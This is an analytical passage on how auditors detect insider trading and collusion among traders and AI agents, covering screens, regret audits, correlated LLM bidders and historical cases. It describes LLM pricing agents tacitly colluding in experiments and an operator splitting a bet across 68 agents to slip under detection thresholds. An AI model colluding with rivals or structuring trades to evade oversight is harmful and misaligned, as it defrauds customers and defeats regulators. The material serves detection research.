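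Analysts at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, also start with traders. They search brokers' records for people who have repeatedly made well-timed trades in the same shares, then look for a shared source such as a colleague or a relative. This can reveal a group whose members' individual records are unremarkable.

Such a search needs its own correction for luck. Suppose each account trades 10 of 4,000 stocks, chosen at random. About one pair of accounts in 750,000 will have three or more stocks in common. But 100,000 accounts form 5 billion pairs, so about 6,700 pairs will match this closely by chance. Real traders crowd into popular stocks, which produces many more matches. Two accounts that buy the same three obscure stocks just before news about each deserve more attention than two that both own Apple, Nvidia and Tesla.

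Prediction markets use similar methods. Kalshi's head of enforcement told ABC News (*'Survival is at stake'*, 2026) that the exchange searches employment records and social media for links between bettors and events. It also matches customers' names against federal lists of paid campaign staff. Polymarket's larger international exchange is harder to police because customers can trade without giving their names. Shana Bautista, who leads its investigations, told NPR (*Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases*, 2026) that one warning sign is four or five new accounts trading in quick succession from the same device.

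Bautista's team of 16 receives hundreds of alerts a day. If 7% of them were correct, a day with 300 alerts would include about 21 real cases. By late October, the team had investigated dozens of election bets. A person familiar with the work told NPR that Polymarket had referred at least two to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of these markets.

Outside investigators can follow money on the blockchain but have no access to device records. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) proposes scoring wallets on their age, previous trading, sources of funds and time of entry. Two wallets with the same unusual source of money may well have the same owner. But investigators can often trace the money only as far as a company that pools thousands of customers' funds. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that Orcas used well-known exchanges more than other longshot bettors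 did, but such pooling frustrated its attempts to identify them. Bautista says her team has always been able to identify potential suspects, which is plausible given how much more data Polymarket holds.

### From a flag to a charge

Gannon Van Dyke, the Army master sergeant accused of betting on the Maduro raid, has pleaded not guilty. According to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026), he faced jury selection in Manhattan on 7 December 2026, and opening statements were due the next day. The charges include theft of government information, commodities fraud and wire fraud.

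Prosecutors have evidence against Van Dyke that no trading log could provide. They say he helped plan the operation, which would have given him access to the information. They also say he signed agreements not to disclose details of his secret missions, which would make the information privileged (Fisher, 2026, *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet*). Mitts told Columbia Law School that Van Dyke was easy to trace because he had used a personal email address.

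The timing comes from the log. The indictment lists thirteen trades between 27 December and 2 January, the day before the raid. Even if the jury accepts all of this, the legal status of the bets is in dispute. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the trial will also have to address whether the contracts were swaps, a class of derivatives covered by federal commodities law.

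In May 2026, federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using inside information to bet on the company's unreleased list of popular searches. Macey and Enriques put the profit at roughly $1.2 million, and Dubach, in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, counts 22 wins in 23 bets. A software engineer's post on X had drawn attention to the trades. The betting record was suspicious enough to justify an investigation, but the charge depends on the Google engineer's access to the company's data.

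Israel has indicted a civilian and a military reservist for allegedly using classified wartime information on Polymarket. The public evidence of insider trading on the American-Israeli strike of February 2026 is weaker. The analytics firm Bubblemaps flagged six newly created wallets that together made about $1.2 million. Their timing and shared bet are highly suspicious, but they don't establish who owned the wallets or where the owners got their information.

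### One operator with many agents

A person who runs many AI agents can split one suspicious bet into many ordinary ones. Van Dyke allegedly staked $33,934. If 68 agents split that evenly, each would stake about $499, just below the minimum position in the Mitts and Ofir screen. Each agent could buy at a different time and from a separate account.

The operator could also prepare the accounts in advance. If each of the 68 agents first bought 100 ordinary contracts at a trading cost of one cent apiece, the group would lose about $68, plus the cost of running the models. No account would then be new or have traded on only one event. A human insider could do the same by hand, but managing 68 convincing histories would take a lot of work.

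Spreading trades across several accounts no longer hides an advantage once the auditor links them, as with the 88 screen names at UltimateBet. The most useful links are shared devices, payment sources, withdrawal addresses and the credentials agents use to send orders. A brokerage that verifies its customers' identities can require every agent to trade under its owner's name. An exchange that requires only an email address to open an account has to infer ownership, and a careful operator can make this harder by giving each agent separate credentials and funds.

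Similar trading is a poor substitute for these records, because agents that share a model may trade alike anyway. The number of possible matches is also enormous, since the 150,000 agent accounts at Robinhood alone form about 11 billion pairs. An auditor who suspects a group should check whether its members trade more alike than agents that use the same model but have unrelated owners.

Evidence of access to inside information can be more direct for an agent than for a person. The software around a model may record every document, message and data feed the model received, so an auditor can check whether a tip arrived before the trade. The operator controls those records and could alter them, but an exchange could require a copy with each order. An insider could still keep the tip out of the records by telling the agents only what to buy.

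## Testing prices and bids for collusion

Linking accounts can expose one operator behind many agents, but agents with separate owners can also earn too much together if they stop competing. Economists have developed tests for such conduct from price-fixing and bid-rigging cases. These tests look for prices or bids that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. Most concern sellers and bidders for contracts, but speculators can collude too, as Dou, Goldstein and Ji found with simulated trading algorithms.

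### Comparing prices with two benchmarks

The most direct test places the observed price on a scale. At the bottom is the competitive benchmark, p_N. In a pricing model this is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, where no seller could earn more by changing its own price alone. At the top is p_M, the price a monopolist would choose if it owned all the sellers. An observed price p then scores

(p − p_N) / (p_M − p_N),

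which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, apply the same formula to profits and call the result the profit gain.

In a test added to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) in February 2026, two agents running on GPT-5.2 set prices against each other for 300 periods in each of 21 runs. The table gives averages for the last 50 periods.

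| | Competitive | Observed | Monopoly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.79 | 1.92 | 71% |
| Profit per firm | 22.29 | 27.19 | 33.75 | 43% |

The two scores differ because prices varied. If both sellers had charged 1.79 in every period, the experiment's demand formula would give each a profit of 32.49, a gain of 89%. Some prices must have been too high, or too far apart, to be that profitable. An auditor who reported only the average price would overstate how well the sellers had done.

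In an experiment, the researchers choose the cost and the demand formula, so both benchmarks are exact. In a real market, the auditor has to estimate them, and a mistake about cost can reverse the conclusion. Each unit cost these sellers 1. If each unit had cost 1.37, the competitive price would have been 1.79, and the same prices would have scored zero.

A high score can also result from poor learning. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which learning algorithms restricted their output and so raised prices. The effect was even larger when the algorithms had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Such algorithms cannot punish a rival for undercutting, so they had probably failed to learn the best strategy. For this reason, many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments, a stricter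 definition than one based on prices alone.

Calvano and colleagues' experiment meets the stricter standard fairly well. It paired algorithms that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error how much each price is worth in each situation. The pairs reached profit gains of 70% to 90%. When the researchers gave future profits much less weight, the gain fell to 16%, as expected if the threat of later punishment had kept prices up. The algorithms also cut their prices after a rival did, then gradually returned to the old level. But they needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this, which made it doubtful that real firms would ever see it happen.

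### What language-model sellers charge

Language-model agents need no such training. Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment on GPT-4 in late 2023 and early 2024. Two agents each set the price for one firm. After every period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could write down plans for its next turn. The agents could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

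The researchers ran each of two prompts 21 times. One prompt repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other noted that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. With both prompts, prices ended above the competitive level. The first prompt led to profits close to a monopolist's, and the second led to an average price of 1.69 and a profit gain of 55%. A firm could easily choose either wording without thinking about its competitors.

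To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues restarted runs from an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 such trials, this raised the next price by an average of 0.039, or about 9% of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. What the agents wrote about price wars therefore had a modest effect on the prices they set.

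The evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker. With the first prompt, a seller whose rival had cut its price by 10 cents charged about 1 cent less in the next period, and about 2 cents less in total over all later periods. At a starting price of 1.79, a seller that undercut by 10 cents for one period would gain about 2.7 in profit and lose about 1.1 through this response, so undercutting would still have been profitable. These are averages, and reactions may have been stronger in some runs, but on these figures the agents kept prices high more because they expected retaliation than because they retaliated.

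Later experiments show that prices depend heavily on how the agents are set up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using language models to set prices. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose one price per period kept prices high against each other, even when the products were identical and every customer bought from the cheaper seller. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and updated a probability distribution over prices every 25 periods. When two of these competed, prices fell towards the competitive level. When agents with different setups competed, one sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly charged slightly less, and both prices stayed well above cost.

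Prices also depend on which model the agents use. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that two agents that valued future profits priced 22% above the competitive benchmark with DeepSeek-R1 and 57% above it with GPT-5-mini. A plain instruction to avoid collusion brought the GPT-5-mini agents to 29% below the benchmark. The reported prices imply a benchmark of about 1.47, as in the example above, so the GPT-5-mini agents charged about 2.31 without the instruction. If the monopoly price is also the same as in the example, 2.31 is well above it, and two sellers charging that much would have a profit gain of only about 15%. The GPT-5-mini agents may therefore have been worse at pricing than the DeepSeek-R1 agents and no better at colluding.

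Having agents use different models does not reliably restore competition. Keppo and colleagues found that a smaller model tended to follow the price set by a larger one, which kept prices up. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also finds price leadership in markets with different models, and reports that models of roughly equal capability differ greatly in their tendency to collude. Models also respond differently to an antitrust overseer, according to *Oversight is Not Compliance* by Anto and Vazquez. An auditor therefore cannot predict an agent's prices from its model or its prompt alone, and has to test the agent as the firm runs it.

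### Sellers that can exchange messages

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran ten sessions in which sellers could message each other and ten in which they could not. In each session, five sellers and five buyers, all running on GPT-4.1, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each agent could trade one lot per round, which cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals.

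| | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| With messages | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $451 (381 to 521) |
| Without messages | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | $613 (385 to 919) |

Sellers that could message each other asked for higher prices, and their asking prices grew more alike over the session, but they did not earn more. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests about 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers had agreed to hold out for prices that buyers often refused.

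An auditor with only the trades would have found this hard to detect, because the price intervals overlap and the group that coordinated more had the lower average profit. The benchmark for a competitive price is also questionable. Agrawal and colleagues use $90, the midpoint between cost and value. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, everyone can trade without a loss at any price from $80 to $100, so standard theory does not single out $90. A price of $96 could reflect hard bargaining rather than collusion.

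Such a price did appear when the prompt included a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission sellers with poor margins. The average trade price rose to $96.26, and was $96.16 when the sellers also knew that an overseer was reading their messages. With the overseer but no threat, it was $86.24. Even the higher prices are ambiguous, because the threat alone could make each seller hold out for a higher price without any agreement between them. The clearest evidence of collusion in the experiment was in the sellers' messages and written plans, which an ordinary trading log would not contain.

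### Bids that should be independent

In an auction, the auditor can compare bidders with each other, which reduces the need to know their costs. Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye proposed two tests in 2003 that do this for contracts that go to the lowest bidder.

One test checks whether bids are independent once the auditor has accounted for public facts. For example, competing firms will all bid more to repair a longer road, so their bids will rise and fall together even without collusion. The auditor predicts each bid from public facts, such as the road's length and the firm's distance from the site, and subtracts the prediction from the actual bid. The correlation between the remainders of two firms' bids is called their residual correlation. It should be close to zero if the firms decide separately and the costs that public facts don't explain are unrelated.

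The other test checks whether bids are exchangeable, meaning that a firm's bid depends on its rivals' circumstances and not on who they are. Suppose firm A bids lower when firm B has a depot near the site, but not when firm C, an equally strong competitor, has one. One explanation is that A knows C will not seriously compete for the job.

Both tests depend on the auditor knowing what the bidders know. Suppose every firm has heard that the ground at one site is hard to dig, but the auditor has not. If such shared knowledge adds variation with a standard deviation of 3 to the bids, and each firm's private costs add variation with a standard deviation of 4, the residual correlation between honest firms will be 9 / (9 + 16), or 0.36. The exchangeability test has the same weakness, because A may know about a handicap of C's that the auditor does not. An AI bidder might also treat two rivals differently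 because of the order in which its prompt lists them.

### Missing close bids

A test that holds whatever the bidders know would avoid this problem. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, developed one after noticing something odd in Japanese public works. They had data on about 7,100 city auctions and 78,000 national ones. For each bid they calculated

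margin = (own bid − lowest rival bid) / reserve price,

where the reserve price is the most the government will pay. A negative margin means that the firm won. In ordinary competition many margins should fall near zero, since some auctions will be close. In the Japanese data there was a gap there. The winning bid tended to stand alone, with few losing bids just above it.

The gap is suspicious because it means that winners could have charged more. If a firm knows that no rival will bid within 1% of it, it can raise its bid by almost 1% and still win. Chassang and colleagues show that if a competitive firm raises all its bids by 1%, it must lose at least about one in every hundred contracts it would have won, whatever its costs are. Otherwise its revenue would rise while its work stayed the same or fell, and it should already have been bidding higher. In parts of the Japanese data, firms could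 have raised their bids slightly and lost almost no contracts.

A cartel, by contrast, has a plausible reason to leave a gap between its members' bids. It has usually decided which member will win, and the gap keeps another member from winning by accident.

The data also suggest that losing firms could have gained by bidding less. In the city auctions, a 2% cut would have raised a firm's chance of winning by 349%. The firm would have earned less per contract but more overall, unless its profit margin was below about 2.6%, so firms probably had a reason for not bidding less.

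Investigations by Japan's competition authority provide a partial check. The authority implicated four groups of firms in the national data: makers of electric traffic signs, bridges, prestressed concrete and floodgates. In three groups the gap disappeared after the investigation began. It remained among the concrete firms, which at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for a while. The gap was also much less marked among bids below 80% of the reserve price, where a cartel is less likely.

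Four cases are a small sample, and Chassang and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. It assumes that winning one contract does not change a firm's costs on the next, which would be wrong for a builder with only one crew. A cartel that avoids the patterns the test looks for will pass. A firm can also fail without colluding, because the test only finds bids that do not maximise the firm's profit. Such false positives matter more for AI agents than for construction companies. The GPT-5.4 agents that raised their offers a cent at a time and never closed the deal also gave up profit without colluding.

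Competition authorities in several countries now run screens on bidding data, and many combine them with machine learning. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites work in which a model trained on cartels from one country could detect cartels in another. These models learn from human cartels that investigators have already exposed. No comparable collection of proven cases exists for AI agents, so good results on construction cartels are weak evidence that the models would detect collusion among AI agents.

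### Auditing regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that a regulator clear a pricing algorithm if its calibrated regret is low. To calculate this regret, the auditor takes each price the seller used and works out how much more the seller would have earned by charging some other price in those periods, with rivals' prices unchanged.

Suppose two sellers like those in the first example both charge 1.79 in every period. Each earns 32.49. If one had charged 1.61 while the other stayed at 1.79, it would have earned 35.95, so its regret is about 3.5 per period. At the competitive price of 1.47, neither seller could have gained by changing its price, so the regret would be zero. The audit catches tacit collusion because colluding sellers pass up profitable price cuts, whatever their reason.

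A simpler measure compares the seller's earnings with those from the best single price for the whole record. This can miss high prices entirely. Suppose two sellers have no costs and always match each other's price, which cycles through $12, $6, $4 and $3. Two customers arrive each day, buy from the cheaper seller and split evenly when prices are equal. Each seller earns $25 every four days. A seller that always charged just under $12 would win both customers on the first day and nobody afterwards, earning slightly less than $24. Always charging just under $6, $4 or $3 would earn about the same. No single price earns more than $25, so this measure doesn't flag the sellers, even though their costs are zero. Calibrated regret does flag them, because undercutting the other seller by a cent each day would have earned almost $50.

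Bichler and colleagues cite a proof about sellers competing with identical products. If two learning algorithms both drive their calibrated regret to zero, their profits fall almost to nothing, but algorithms that eliminate only the simpler kind of regret can keep prices high.

The regulator still needs to know something about costs. A seller that charges 1.79 has a regret of 3.5 if its cost is 1, but none if its cost is 1.37. Hartline, Long and Zhang's test uses the lowest regret that any plausible cost implies, which favors the seller. If that lowest regret is at least twice the permitted level, the seller will fail the test with high probability, given a long enough record. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) found in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that a regulator who knows very little about the cost may fail to detect high prices at all.

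The auditor must also estimate how prices that the seller rarely tried would have performed. The 2024 version of the test required an algorithm to give every price some chance of being chosen. The 2025 version drops this requirement, so the audit is practical for more sellers. It still requires a record of the probabilities with which the algorithm chose each price. A language-model agent like those in Fish and colleagues' experiment outputs only the price it chose, but an auditor with access to the model could estimate the probabilities by giving it the same prompt many times.

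Zhang (2025), in *Too Noisy to Collude?*, notes that passing the audit clears a seller, but failing it does not prove collusion, because a seller that prices badly on its own will also have high regret.

### Two bidders with one model

All the price and regret tests so far examine one agent's record at a time, so they can miss harm that comes from correlation between agents' choices.

Suppose two bidders each offer a random amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and the seller receives the higher bid. If the bids are independent, the chance that both are below x is x², so the higher bid averages 2/3. If the two bidders always offer the same amount, the higher bid averages 1/2, and the seller receives a quarter less on average. Yet each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases, with bids spread evenly between 0 and 1.

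If collusion changes only the dependence between bidders, a test of one bidder's bids cannot detect it. A test with a 5% false-positive rate will flag these colluding bidders 5% of the time, however many bids it examines. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove this for any test of a single bidder's bids. Regret audits did no better in their simulations, because honest bidders whose bids vary for unexplained reasons already have some regret, and correlation between bidders did not increase it. Comparing pairs of bidders, as Bajari and Ye do, can reveal the dependence.

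Agents can bid alike without an agreement, since two firms might run the same language model on the same public information. Xu and colleagues tested whether this is enough to produce similar bids by having models bid in auctions for simulated orders. They gave each of 20 models, from 19 developers, three different prompts, which made 60 agents. Each agent bid in 200 rounds at each of five temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They then measured how much correlation remained between agents after removing progressively more of what an auditor could explain. The table gives the results at a temperature of 0.3.

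| What the auditor accounts for | Same model, different prompts | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Two of six features of the order | 0.110 | 0.023 |
| All six features | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| All six, plus their squares and interactions | 0.053 | 0.0001 |

After the strictest adjustment, agents on the same model still bid slightly alike (0.053, 95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078), while agents on different models did not. The average ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 across developers, so sharing a model does not always have this effect.

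A correlation of 0.053 is very small. If two bids follow a bell curve with an average of $100 and a standard deviation of $10, the higher one averages $105.64 when they are independent and $105.49 when they have this correlation, so the seller loses 15 cents. An auditor would need about 2,200 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation in a single pair of agents. Xu and colleagues could detect it with 200 rounds only because they had 60 pairs.

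The result also depends on the temperature. With the strictest adjustment, the correlation was 0.070 at a temperature of 0, 0.053 at 0.3, 0.009 at 0.6, and just below zero at 1.0 and 1.4. The confidence interval excludes zero only at 0.3. Xu and colleagues found no sign of the effect at 1.0, which was OpenAI's default temperature when Fish and colleagues ran their experiments. Most of the 20 models were small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the figures may not apply to the models that firms use now.

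Xu and colleagues contradict themselves about the strength of their evidence for the temperature effect. In the abstract, they report that the correlation falls as temperature rises, with a p-value of 0.002, but in the introduction they describe the decline as falling short of conventional significance. The discrepancy comes from two tests described in the appendix. A test on the five average correlations gives a p-value of 0.083, while a test that uses all the pairs and shuffles temperatures within each developer gives 0.002. The second test uses far more of the data and is the better guide to whether there is a trend. However, the trend is less smooth than the abstract suggests, since the strictest estimates rise slightly at the end of the temperature range.

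Trading agents may resemble each other more than these bidders did. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Spiro that found correlations of 0.77 to 0.78 between the forecasting errors of three independently developed models. They suggest that forecasts have a correct answer that all good models approach, whereas there is no single correct bid. Agents in a prediction market trade on forecasts, so even agents running on different models could often make the same mistakes and take the same side of the market.

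### How alike honest bidders are

An auditor who compares pairs of bidders has to decide how much correlation is too much. If honest bidders were independent, the auditor could keep lowering the threshold as the record grew, because chance correlations shrink with more data. Xu and colleagues tested the assumption of independence on the Ethereum blockchain, where specialised firms called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have them added to the chain. They collected 77,684 bids by 39 builders over 24 days.

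Many builders' bids move almost together, partly because one company may lawfully bid under several names. With all pairs included, flagging only 5% of them would have required a threshold of about 0.91. Removing the pairs known to share an operator lowered the threshold to 0.81. Removing pairs that regularly submitted bids at the same moment, which may indicate shared equipment, lowered it to 0.50.

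More data did not help. For 55 pairs with long records, going from 100 rounds to 3,000 lowered the threshold needed to account for chance alone from 0.15 to 0.03, but the actual threshold fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. The bidders really were that similar, and the extra rounds only made the estimate of their similarity more precise.

An auditor using a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81 could not detect a correlation of 0.053. Even bidders who coordinated quite closely could stay below the threshold. Xu and colleagues calculate that five builders with a correlation just under 0.50 could take 4.6% of the sellers' revenue, or 10.6% if the threshold were at its uncleaned level.

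The comparison has two weaknesses. Ethereum's builders do not run on language models, so honest language-model bidders might be much less correlated, and a useful threshold might be lower. The remaining pairs also may not all be honest, because the researchers removed only those they could link to one operator and treated the rest as lawful. If some of the rest were colluding, the true threshold for honest bidders is below 0.50.

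### Counting independent decision-makers

Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should ask how many independent decision-makers such a market has, whatever the reason that some of them act as one, and stop trying to separate conspiracy from lawful similarity. In their data, five pairs of builder names, each pair belonging to a single company, looked like conspirators because they had correlations of up to 0.99 and almost never outbid each other.

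The researchers measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each participant's share. If four firms each have a quarter of a market, the index is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and dividing 1 by the index gives the number of firms, 4. For one day of Ethereum bidding, they calculated the index from the share of time that each builder held the highest bid.

| How the auditor groups the bidders | Participants | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
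|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 40 | 0.066 | 15.3 |
| By known operator | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| By known operator and similar bidding | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

A market that appeared to have 40 competitors was about as concentrated as one with four equal firms. A regulator can act on this concentration without proving that anyone conspired, for instance by limiting how much of a market one operator may control.

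Grouping by known operator is more reliable than grouping by similar bidding, though similar bidding is a good clue to common ownership. At a similarity threshold of 0.80, the method identified 96% of the pairs known to share an operator and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other pairs. But the known pairs came from only six operators. At one setting, the method merged two separately labeled companies that together held 17.5% of the top bids. If such companies are competitors, counting them as one makes the market look more concentrated than it is.

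It is less clear how to count agents that share a model but have different owners. Counting two agents with a correlation of 0.053 as one decision-maker would greatly exaggerate how alike they are, but even a correlation this small matters in a large group. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which adjusts for bets that win or lose together, applies here too. If 100 agents have a pairwise correlation of 0.053, their average bid varies as much as that of 16 independent agents. For 1,000 agents, the equivalent is only 19. At a temperature of 1, where Xu and colleagues found no correlation, 1,000 agents would count as 1,000. A platform that knows which model each agent runs on could measure the correlation in its own records before deciding how to count them.

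## Telling private information apart from collusion

Suppose the profits of agents A and B rise and fall together. The agents may have the same source of information, may have stopped competing with each other, or both. The table shows what an auditor should expect in each case.

| | Private information only | Collusion only | Informed agents that collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Move towards the true value | Move away from the competitive benchmark | Move towards the true value, but less than if the agents competed |
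| Timing of gains | Often just before news | Spread over ordinary trading | Often just before news |
| Who loses | Anyone on the other side, including other suspects | Customers outside the group | Traders outside the group |
| Several agents' profits | Rise together only if the agents share a source | Rise together | Rise together |
| An uninformed competitor enters | Little change | Profits fall unless it joins | Little change |
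| An equally informed competitor enters | Profits fall | Profits fall unless it joins | Profits fall unless it joins |

Timing is one of the better ways to tell private information from collusion. Sellers that have stopped undercutting each other earn extra margin every day, while an agent with tips earns most of its money shortly before announcements. But an agent with a steady, weak signal also earns a little every day, so evenly spread gains don't rule out private information. Another useful test is whether an uninformed competitor can enter and win business, because a newcomer can undercut a high price without private information but can't easily take business from someone who knows what the asset is worth.

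Profits that rise together are consistent with either private information or collusion, and so are profits that fall when a well-informed rival arrives. Losses help distinguish the two only if the suspected agents trade with each other. If agent A regularly makes money at agent B's expense, the two are probably not colluding.

### Offshore oil leases

In the 1950s and 1960s, the US government auctioned leases to drill for oil and gas off Louisiana and Texas. Firms submitted sealed bids, and the highest bidder paid what it had bid. *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* (Hendricks and Porter, 1988) compares "wildcat" tracts, in areas where nobody had drilled, with "drainage" tracts, which lay next to a known deposit. The dollar figures are averages per tract, in millions of 1972 dollars.

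| | Wildcat | Drainage |
|---|---|---|
| Tracts sold | 1,056 | 144 |
| Tracts that produced oil or gas | 36% | 60% |
| Bidders per tract | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| Winning bid | $2.67 | $5.76 |
| Value after drilling costs | $5.27 | $13.51 |
| Winner's net profit | $1.22 | $4.63 |

Drainage tracts were safer and nearly four times as profitable, yet they attracted fewer bidders. The difference in profit is only about twice its standard error, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger.

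Hendricks and Porter examined 114 drainage tracts next to earlier federal leases. Firms that already owned a neighbouring tract had drilled there, while outsiders had to rely on seismic surveys and whatever production they could observe. The neighbouring firms earned about 44% of the tracts' value, and outsiders roughly broke even.

### Why outsiders break even

Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Milgrom and Weber (1983), in *Competitive bidding and proprietary information*, worked out how firms should bid when one knows more than the rest. In their model, the uninformed bidders make no profit on average.

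Suppose a tract is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 million, and only the neighbour knows the amount. In equilibrium, the neighbour bids half of the true value. If the only outsider bids $30 million, it wins whenever the tract is worth less than $60 million. Such tracts are worth $30 million on average, so the outsider breaks even. It also breaks even with any other bid up to $50 million.

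The outsiders can't all stay away, because the neighbour would then bid almost nothing, and an outsider could win valuable tracts by bidding slightly more. They bid unpredictably, so that their highest bid is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $50 million. The neighbour then does best by bidding half the tract's value. It wins half the auctions and earns an average of $16.7 million per auction, while the government receives $33.3 million. Adding more outsiders would not change these figures.

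Now suppose a second neighbour also knows the value. If the two compete, each has a reason to outbid the other until the price reaches the tract's full value, and neither profits. If they agree that only one will bid, they have $16.7 million to share. In this example, the two firms profit from the information only if they also collude.

### What the neighbours' bids revealed

The leases fit the theory well. Outsiders lost money on tracts that no neighbour bid for, and made money on tracts where they outbid a neighbour. Neighbours won 62% of the tracts they bid for, or about half of all 114 tracts. The number of outsiders bidding did not significantly affect neighbours' bids, which is what one would expect if neighbours' profit came from information.

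The bids also show that neighbours knew more than outsiders. Public facts and outsiders' bids together explained only 15% of the variation in how profitable tracts turned out to be. Public facts and neighbours' bids explained 64%, and all three together explained 70%. Hendricks and Porter point out that if lower drilling costs explained neighbours' higher profits, outsiders' bids should have tracked the tracts' value too.

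Hendricks and Porter conclude that outsiders had no useful private information, but one of their tests has an error. They compare a statistic of 3.22 with a 5% threshold of 3.71, which is the value with the test's two degrees-of-freedom parameters swapped. The correct threshold is about 2.2, so the outsiders' bids did add statistically significant information. The neighbours' bids added far more, so the main conclusion still holds.

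Better information doesn't fully explain the neighbours' profits, because 74 of the tracts had more than one neighbouring firm. If those firms had competed on equal information, they should have bid away most of the profit. Yet only 16 or 17 of the 74 tracts (the paper gives both numbers) drew bids from more than one neighbour, and profits there were not significantly lower than on tracts with a single neighbour. Neighbours also bid less when there were more of them. In theory, competing bids at this level of uncertainty should rise with the number of neighbours up to about four, and only ten tracts had that many.

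Among tracts with several neighbours, those that drew bids from more than one neighbour were substantially more profitable than those that drew a bid from only one. Hendricks and Porter suggest that the neighbours may have added losing bids to convince the government that they were competing. The government could reject the highest bid on a tract if it considered that bid too low, and did so on 15% of drainage tracts.

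However, the bids would look much the same if only one neighbour had learned anything useful from drilling and the others knew no more than outsiders. Hendricks and Porter accept that their results may fit this explanation. To rule it out, an auditor would need to know which firms had drilled close enough to learn about the tract.

### Informed traders that hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied collusion among traders who all have the same private information. They adapted Kyle's model so that several informed traders meet repeatedly. In each period, they trade a new asset whose true value v they know exactly, while the public knows only its expected value p₀. If n informed traders compete, each of them orders

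(v − p₀) / ((n + 1)λ)

shares, where λ is the price impact. Together they move the price n/(n + 1) of the way from p₀ to v, on average. If they act as a cartel, they move it only halfway, however many of them there are. Two competing traders would move the price two-thirds of the way, so a cartel of two makes prices less accurate. It also earns 12.5% more, if the price impact stays the same.

The researchers then replaced the informed traders with Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. When there was little noise trading, two such algorithms earned about 10% more than competing traders would, or about 75% of the way from competitive profits to a cartel's. By the formula above, each ordered about one-eighth less than a competing trader would, and the price moved about 58% of the way to the true value.

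These algorithms were both informed and colluding, but an auditor could easily notice that they were informed and miss the collusion. Their trades made prices more accurate than they would have been without any informed traders, so the usual test for informed trading would flag them. To detect the collusion, the auditor would have to know that two competing traders would have moved the price further.

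The algorithms learned to restrain their trading in one of two ways, depending on the market. When prices revealed enough about other traders' orders, the algorithms used price-trigger strategies. Each one traded cautiously as long as the last price had moved no more than expected, given what the asset turned out to be worth. A larger move suggested that somebody had traded aggressively, and all the algorithms then traded aggressively for a while, which reduced everyone's profit.

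Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected noise order after training. When the order was about 0.25% of a trader's usual order, the algorithms did not react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they all traded more aggressively in the next period and slightly more aggressively than usual in the one after. The increase in the next period was similar for all three sizes. When the researchers hid the last price from the algorithms, the excess profit disappeared.

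Price-trigger strategies work only when there is little noise trading and many investors ignore news about the asset, buying when its price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. Without such investors, the market is close to Kyle's original model. Informed traders must then trade cautiously to protect their advantage, and prices reveal too little about anyone's orders for these strategies to work.

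When noise trading was heavy, or these investors were scarce, the algorithms traded cautiously because they shared a learning bias. Suppose an algorithm places a large buy order when noise traders happen to be buying too. The price jumps and the algorithm loses heavily. It then avoids large orders, so it never learns that the loss was bad luck. If the noise traders happen to sell instead, the large order is unusually profitable. The algorithm repeats it and soon learns what such orders usually earn. Because the algorithms correct overestimates of what large orders earn but not underestimates, they all trade too cautiously, and they all profit from the others' caution.

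An auditor who can compare several markets may be able to tell which mechanism is producing the excess profit. More noise trading weakens price-trigger collusion but strengthens the effect of the learning bias. Price-trigger collusion is also stronger when the algorithms value future profits more, but the value they place on future profits makes little difference to the bias. Adding informed traders reduces the excess profit under both mechanisms.

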